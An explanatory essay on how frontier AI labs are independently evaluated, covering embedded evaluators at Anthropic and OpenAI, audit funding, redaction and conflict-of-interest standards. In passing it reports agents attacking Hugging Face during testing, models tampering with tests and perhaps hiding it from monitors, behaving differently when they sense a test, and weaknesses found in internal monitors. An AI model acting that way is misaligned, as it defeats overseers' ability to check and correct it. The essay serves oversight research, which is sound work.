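Competing developers can evidently fund outside experts together. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports science, announced a $15 million effort to pay mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026)). But these experts will check proofs and papers, and a developer has much less to lose if they find an error in a proof than if an auditor finds that its new model is dangerous.

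The assessment fund would still depend on the companies whose models it assessed. If one developer supplied 40% of the budget and could leave at any time, the fund's managers would be as tempted to please it as a single auditor would be, and they might quietly stop assigning the strictest evaluators to its models. A law that made contributions compulsory would fix much of this. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators would help too, because the managers would no longer choose who assessed each model.

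Pooling the money also wouldn't give evaluators access to a model. A developer could pay its full contribution and still offer them only two days with a restricted version. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need sufficient access, and suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis, but the fund they describe has no power to demand access. The fund would also need rules about evaluators owning shares in developers or moving to jobs with them, since pooled funding doesn't remove those conflicts of interest.

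The plan also has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings. It would give evaluators less reason to please the developer, but careless evaluators would earn as much as careful ones. Setting aside part of the budget to repeat a random sample of assessments would be a cheap improvement, at least for repeatable tests.

### Where the Gujarat result may not carry over

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because everyone agreed on how to measure smoke. The second team used the same equipment and procedures at the same chimney, and the law set the limit for particulates at 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If the auditor reported 140 and the second team found 300, the auditor had to explain the difference.

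For a few AI tests, such as automated benchmarks, a second evaluator could rerun a fifth of the test and expect a similar score if the setup is identical. But even on FrontierMath, whose problems have definite answers that a computer can check, two organisations reported scores of 25% and 10% for models with the same name.

Most of the risks that worry people about frontier models are much harder to measure. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure how much a model would help a novice build a weapon, or whether it would sabotage its developer's work. Two honest teams could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. Paying evaluators for accuracy could then do harm, because accuracy could only be measured by agreement with the second team. An evaluator would lose money for reporting a danger that others usually miss.

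An audit's effect also depends on whether a regulator can act on it. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. Pollution fell where penalties were likely and hardly changed elsewhere. Similarly, an honest report on an AI model may change very little if nobody has the power to delay the release.

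The market for AI evaluation is also far smaller. The Gujarat researchers could spread hundreds of factories among 42 audit firms in the first year, but there are only a few frontier developers and not many qualified evaluators. Learning how a developer's systems work can take months, so frequent reassignment would waste a lot of expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings like this. A developer that can't dismiss its evaluator for three years has less influence over the report, although the two sides may also become friendly in that time.

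Even in Gujarat, factories knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution-control equipment harder on those days. An AI developer could similarly give evaluators a more cautious version of its model than the one it plans to sell. A well-paid, randomly assigned evaluator would then report accurately on the wrong model, and repeating the test on that version would only confirm the result. To catch this, someone would have to rerun part of the test on the released version without telling the developer when.

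## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access close to an employee's. He wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Embedded evaluators can see which version of a model the company plans to sell, so the company would find it harder to show them a specially cautious one.

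The proposal was the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Amodei worried that AI was speeding up work on its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during testing. In later steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. A company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have, which embedded evaluators could verify.

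Anthropic committed to this first step on its own. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports Amodei's promise that evaluators would stay permanently, see what the company's own risk-assessment teams see, and publish without its editorial control. The essay appeared days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

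*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that rival executives Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed support within hours. Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

### The comparison with bank and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside some banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They walk around the site and talk to staff, and over months they learn what normal operation looks like, which helps them notice changes. An embedded evaluator could get to know an AI developer in the same way.

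The evaluators would have less power than the bank and nuclear inspectors they are compared to, who work for public authorities. A US national bank can't turn away federal examiners, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down. If METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as an example, found that Anthropic had broken a safety promise, it could tell the company and the public. But it would have no legal power to hold back a model, demand a document or stay in the building. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

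METR has one advantage over US bank examiners, which is that it can publish its conclusions. Examiners' ratings are confidential by law, so the public rarely learns what they think of a particular bank. But publishing conclusions helps only if someone reacts, such as a customer, a legislator or the company's own staff.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to go public. Ough suggests that the plan might last because it could help the companies avoid legislation. These suspicions are fair, but Amodei had also asked for laws. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed embedded evaluators among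 five elements that AI legislation should have. Until such a law passes, each company decides whom to admit and on what terms.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement with outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them.

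In September, Amodei had reserved the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The exception for proprietary information matters most, because a company can reasonably apply that label to nearly everything about how it trains a model, including most of the evidence an evaluator would want to cite.

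Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic pays Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

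Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access isn't enough and that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Embedded evaluations are especially hard to repeat, because another evaluator can't rerun a test that depends on documents only the first one is allowed to read.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each gets a specific assignment and the access OpenAI thinks it needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors might see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

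Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has published the most detailed description of an outside evaluator's assignment at Anthropic or OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tough tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal the subversion. Apollo plans two public reports.

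METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and compare them with what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that one run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess the monitors.

Goodfire has a different role. Its researchers will examine how models work internally to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but an organisation that recently discussed a sale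 to OpenAI would still have trouble presenting itself as OpenAI's auditor.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, so they are the clearest comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
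|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a larger assessment intended for 2027 |
| Payment | None for its first assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
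| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted report.

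The rule on internal models keeps some of the most important findings from the public. Companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and Transluce will examine at least one such model. If it finds that the model deceives its users, the board committee will learn this without the public being told. Outsiders can already get results about released models more easily.

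OpenAI can also request delays to publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that the company hasn't fixed. But companies replace their models quickly, and a report on a model's behaviour is much less useful if it appears after a newer model has replaced that one.

The OpenAI pilots end on a fixed date unless the company renews them. Anthropic promised permanent access, but the promise isn't binding. A company probably wouldn't expel METR, since this would look very bad. It could more easily narrow METR's next assignment or take longer to answer its requests.

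### How far OpenAI's version falls short

Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

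OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Apollo's agreement also lets it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as a gap in the logs. This protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken remarks, but it also gives the company some control over whether their statements are published. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

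Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, which is plausible, but Altman's promise went further. The narrow assignments do have one benefit, which is that a team with four months to answer four questions may produce a clearer result than one that can look at anything and must decide where to begin.

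### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

METR published its first results under Anthropic's high-access arrangement on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of the increase came from AI doing the research.

METR's staff began work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on 29 October. The work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

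The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to track models' capabilities. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It settled on about twice the historical rate for well-specified tasks and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

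METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it called that figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

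A companion report shows more clearly what inside access can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

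METR was right about this. Measurements of this kind are far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so "not yet" made the result sound much firmer than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing with the company.

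Anthropic kept some control over what METR examined. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Such a check would be very useful for Amodei's plan, because a company that promises to slow down and put more effort into safety should be able to show that it is using its computing power that way.

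METR has also tested the monitors meant to catch misbehaving AI agents inside companies. METR says one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did a similar three-week exercise inside OpenAI and also found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but that METR hasn't verified this.

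### Why the final version is too late to start testing

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

Apollo's first reason is that a company starts using a model internally long before anyone else can. The model could escape its developer's control, or deliberately plant flaws in the next model it is helping to build, before outsiders get access. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who receives a finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every internal use or what staff do when an alert arrives. Many models can also now recognise a test and may behave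 better because of it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

An invented example shows what a late test can miss. A company saves a copy of its model every week during training. In week 6, the model tampers with its tests on 8% of tasks. The company changes the training, and by week 10 its monitor catches tampering on only 1%. An outsider who receives only the week-10 model might also find 1% and report a small problem. An embedded evaluator with all ten copies would ask whether the model had stopped tampering or learned to hide it. The evaluator could check by testing the copies from weeks 6 and 10 on new tasks where tampering leaves traces the monitor doesn't look for.

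Apollo had something to gain from this argument, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time. But Anthropic's experience also supports the argument. Its own staff were able to discard three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview only because they were watching the model while it trained.

Working inside a company gives evaluators a way to find out why a model behaves as it does. Evaluators still have to test the finished product that people will use, because companies add filters and other safeguards around the time of release.

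### When the model knows who is asking

In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they think the user is. This effect is closely related to evaluation awareness and could affect embedded evaluators in particular. Krywko describes the study in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The researchers gave models the same underlying tasks but changed who seemed to be asking, so differences in the answers should have come from the user's apparent identity.

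The effects were small on average. The models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models, so evaluators can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect it.

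An effect can be large on a few tasks even when the average is small, so an evaluator would want to know which tasks those are. For example, if a model's rate of unsafe answers differs by 20 percentage points on five tasks out of 100 and not at all on the other 95, the average difference is one point.

Embedded evaluators may work on company devices and accounts, which could lead a model to treat them as company staff. Their results would then look a little too good. The evaluators could copy Transluce's design and run each test under several identities, including an ordinary customer's. If the results match, the evaluator's identity probably isn't skewing that test.

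Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would go further and sample what a model does in ordinary use, without cues that it is being observed. Steinhardt is less convinced, because random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. They disagree partly about what a test is for. Ordinary use better shows how often a known fault occurs, while evaluators can use deliberate tests to look for faults that no customer has triggered yet.

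### Friendship and dependence

Chiodo's main worry about embedding is that evaluators will soon become almost friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. They get a badge and a desk, he told Krywko, and go to Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing. Von Arx agrees that interviews matter, because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Keeping evaluators away from staff would protect their independence, but they would learn much less. Rotating them regularly seems better. A new evaluator could join every few months while others stay long enough to understand the systems, and someone who has never worked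 in the building could review the draft report.

METR has already faced this kind of problem. One member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Gyges also points to wider connections, which METR acknowledges. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR might have to withdraw from the work.

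An accountant's standard would be ideal, but it would rule out many of the few people qualified for the work. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match every role on the development team, because it can't properly audit a job that none of its members understands. Six people can't match every role at a frontier developer, so METR has to choose its subjects carefully.

Dependence on access may be a bigger problem than friendship. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, which is good evidence of its independence. An evaluator that only one company would admit might be less willing to criticise that company.

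### Who decides what to redact

Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards accepts that Amodei ruled out redacting findings just because they are unfavourable, but expects political and commercial interests to determine what gets cut. Von Arx and other critics of OpenAI's programme focus on access, but the public gains little from more access if evaluators can't explain what they saw.

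Companies have a reasonable case for some redactions. If Anthropic has found a much faster way to train models, publishing it would help every competitor and speed up the race that Amodei says he wants to slow. An evaluator that leaked such secrets would also never get access again. A complete ban on redaction would probably leave the public with shallower reports, because companies would share less with evaluators.

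METR's experience supports Edwards more than Amodei, though. Anthropic followed its own rules, as far as anyone can tell, and still removed most of the best evidence. It justified the cuts on competitive grounds, which outsiders cannot assess. Even acting in good faith, the company has a much stronger incentive to redact too much than too little.

Letting evaluators describe the cuts helps a good deal, because readers then know how much they are taking on trust. METR could say which conclusions rested on hidden evidence, and Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. Transluce's unredacted report will also go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has more authority over the company than METR does but isn't an outsider. A regulator, or a second evaluator with no previous ties to either side, could provide an independent check by reading both versions and stating publicly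 whether the cuts were justified.

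## Independence standards, accredited audit firms and levels of assurance

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated their own terms with outside evaluators, so "independent" means something slightly different in each agreement. Some evaluators have responded by writing a common standard for themselves. Accounting and certification firms argue that their profession already has most of the rules AI audits need.

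### The AI Evaluator Forum and its letter

The evaluators' standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, SecureBio, the think tank RAND, a Princeton University project that compares AI agents, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs.

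On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It had more than 100 signatories at first and eventually more than 200, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their employers.

The signatories want every frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. They say evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, and should be able to report findings directly to the company's board. They also say the company shouldn't be able to sue evaluators over an unflattering report, and that evaluators' funding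 should continue if they write one.

Two of the letter's demands are weaker than they look. Evaluators must not accept a reward that depends on their findings, but a company can still pay a flat fee and hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, which is how factories in Gujarat influenced their auditors. The letter also lets companies redact material to protect intellectual property, security or privacy, as long as the redaction process has a time limit. The limit stops a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but it doesn't guarantee that the redacted material will ever be published.

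The letter isn't binding, either. Transluce's chief executive signed it, and two months later Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI with far less access than the letter calls for. Transluce was open about this, and some access is probably better than none. But Transluce chairs the Forum, and if it can't get these terms, smaller evaluators are unlikely to.

### What AEF-1 requires

The letter refers to an older and more detailed document, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the Forum issued in December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation that meets it for one evaluation may not meet it for the next.

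*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the standard's conditions on access, resources and control over the analysis. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, quotes the standard's rules on ownership and employment and is the most detailed criticism of it. The table compares these rules with the September letter.

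| Subject | AEF-1 | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The developer under test must not control the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor holds in it. | No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator. |
| Payment | The developer must not have financial control over the evaluator. | No reward should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier companies. |
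| Employment | Evaluators must state whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. | Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and reduce them. |
| Access | Evaluators need at least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals, plus enough time and computing power. | Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees. |
| Publication | The evaluator decides how to present the results. | The evaluator has full editorial control, subject to limited redactions. |

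Open-ended queries let evaluators ask the model any questions they like, not just those the developer has approved. This is a low minimum because it gives evaluators only black-box access.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to meet this requirement, allows developers to pay for an evaluation if Transluce discloses the payment. Apparently, then, a fee doesn't count as financial control. Transluce says it hasn't yet done any paid evaluations.

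METR used AEF-1 for a May 2026 report on frontier risks, and Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models respond to mental-health problems. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. But evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and no outside body appears to verify their answers.

### Job offers and former employers

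Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism concerns the word "simultaneously" in the checklist's employment question, which limits the question to people who work for an AI developer during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer "no".

This has already happened. METR recorded "no" for its assessment at Anthropic, although one member of the team had discussed a job there. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, and that the AEF-1 checklist did not show his former job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote Transluce's mental-health evaluation, which tested GPT-4o.

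Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which clearly include a pending job offer. METR did disclose the job discussions, though not in response to the checklist question. But the standard relies on evaluators to recognise such conflicts without being specifically asked about them.

The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The Forum could easily improve its question by copying that period and adding a line about job offers. Evaluators would only have to disclose these ties, so the change wouldn't exclude anyone from a field already short of people.

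### Competitors and relatives

AEF-1 prohibits a company from controlling the evaluator that tests its model, but it only requires disclosure when a competitor has a stake in the evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator assessing Anthropic's model if the evaluator disclosed it. A rival has a motive to make the results look bad, which readers who worry only about leniency may overlook.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. There is no public evidence that the investment gave Anthropic any control, and Goodfire's work is closer to research than to auditing. Still, AEF-1 would require disclosure if Anthropic has kept its stake. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't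 vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The Forum's own letter is also stricter than AEF-1, because it rules out ownership by any frontier company.

Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who then offers him a job there. No specific question in the checklist would reveal either the shares or the offer. Transluce's policy removes people from an evaluation if they, a spouse or partner, or a dependant have a significant financial interest in the developer, but it also doesn't cover an adult sister.

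Any rule about relatives needs a limit, because a disclosure form that covered every cousin and former colleague would be unworkable. But the form could cover shares an evaluator has recently given away with one question, and the evaluator would remember the gift.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Many evaluators rely on donations rather than money from developers, but some donors are rich because of AI. Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came without conditions, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

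Even an unconditional donation can create some dependence. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value and its employees halved their donations, Transluce would lose about 16% of its revenue. The figures also suggest a possible bias against OpenAI, which critics of cosy relationships might not expect. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI and gets over five times as much from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

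Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader argument about the Forum's members, which by then numbered twelve. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the companies' inspectors. He also uses METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

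For many outsiders the answer is probably yes, at least a little. But the comparison leaves out why some of these people give. AVERI has also received donations from employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage describes in The Decoder as people who know what goes on inside and want more accountability. That's plausible, and someone who wanted lenient audits could get them more cheaply than by funding an institute that campaigns for strict ones. It would still help to know who the donors are and what they own. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Transluce's policy is better because Transluce publishes the percentages, though not the value of the donors' remaining shares.

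*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the evaluators and funders behind 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. The outside evaluators repeatedly get their money from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and this funding is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. If one large donor changed its priorities, several supposedly separate evaluators could shrink at the same time.

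### The fear of losing access

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Adan and colleagues describe the same problem as implicit pressure to avoid findings that might put access at risk. No disclosure form can remove this conflict, because every evaluator who depends on a developer's permission has it.

METR had already resisted this pressure before it criticised Anthropic's redactions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. This public criticism didn't end the relationship, and three months later METR started work inside Anthropic with much greater access.

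However, METR is unusually well known, and expelling it would have embarrassed the company. A new group with four staff might not expect the same treatment. Nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to publish, either. Only an outside rule could remove the pressure, such as a law that guarantees access or a fixed term that the company can't end early.

People involved with the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after his November post and pointed him to AEF-1. He published more detailed criticisms on 3 December, and nobody appears to have published a reply yet.

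### The effective altruism objection

Some politicians and executives distrust the evaluators for a different reason. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters consider AI a threat to human survival. Some White House officials also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies.

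Curi gives two examples. The first is that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. The second is that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

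The reply about timing is good, but a cautious policy would also consider when the couple first knew the board seat was possible. The field's small size explains why these ties are so common but doesn't make them harmless. It is a reason to disclose them and have someone else review the work, but little reason to ignore them.

The two accusations imply opposite biases. An evaluator who fears that AI will end humanity might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at the company might play it down. These biases won't reliably cancel out, because the same person could be alarmist about distant catastrophes and lenient about a friend's sloppy logging. Using several evaluators with different viewpoints, as the letter demands, would help if companies also invited people who don't share the field's usual assumptions. An economist or a hospital safety inspector may ask questions that don't occur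 to anyone in the existing network.

### Accredited audit firms

Avani Desai offers a rival model in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for Fortune. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if developers had to buy them. She complains that companies have promised independent assessments of their safeguards, but no one has defined who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. As a result, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

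She proposes applying the rules that auditors already follow in finance and cybersecurity. Assessors would disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and have outsiders review the quality of their work. A firm that helped design a safety control shouldn't audit it. The audit report should also list what the auditors left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

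Accreditation bodies check the audit firms themselves. For example, the American body ANAB checks that a firm is competent and impartial enough to certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The firm then inspects its clients. Schellman says it was the first firm ANAB accredited for this standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, says ANAB granted the first such accreditation in September 2024.

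The accountants' professional body AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to sell a product that combines a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai calls the combined product a promising step, but her firm, Schellman, can sell it and was the first authorised auditor of AIUC-1.

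The offering doesn't yet address the main questions about frontier models. Quarterly tests could give a bank useful evidence about whether its customer-service agent leaks account details, but they wouldn't show whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen or would sabotage its developer's research.

Accreditation doesn't change who pays the auditor, either. Gujarat's auditors were certified, but most of them were still dishonest. An accredited firm that a developer chooses and pays has much the same incentive as they did, though a larger firm has more of a reputation to lose.

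The commercial model has ties to the network that Bak-Coleman criticises. AIUC helps fund AVERI, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to advise Transluce and signed the Forum's letter. Replacing non-profit evaluators with certified products would therefore remove fewer of these ties than a buyer might expect.

### What accountants can check

If a developer reports that its biology filter blocked 99% of 2,000 dangerous requests, an accountant is well placed to check most of that claim. The accountant can get the full list of test runs to see whether the developer left out the bad ones, recount the 20 requests that got through, and confirm that the developer released the same filter it tested. Company records should also show who approved the release and whether anyone fixed the 20 failures.

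None of this shows whether the 2,000 requests were a good test. A specialist in model behaviour would ask whether they resembled what a determined attacker would try, and whether the 20 failures included the most dangerous requests. The specialist might also check whether the model behaves differently when a request looks like a test, which no approval record would show.

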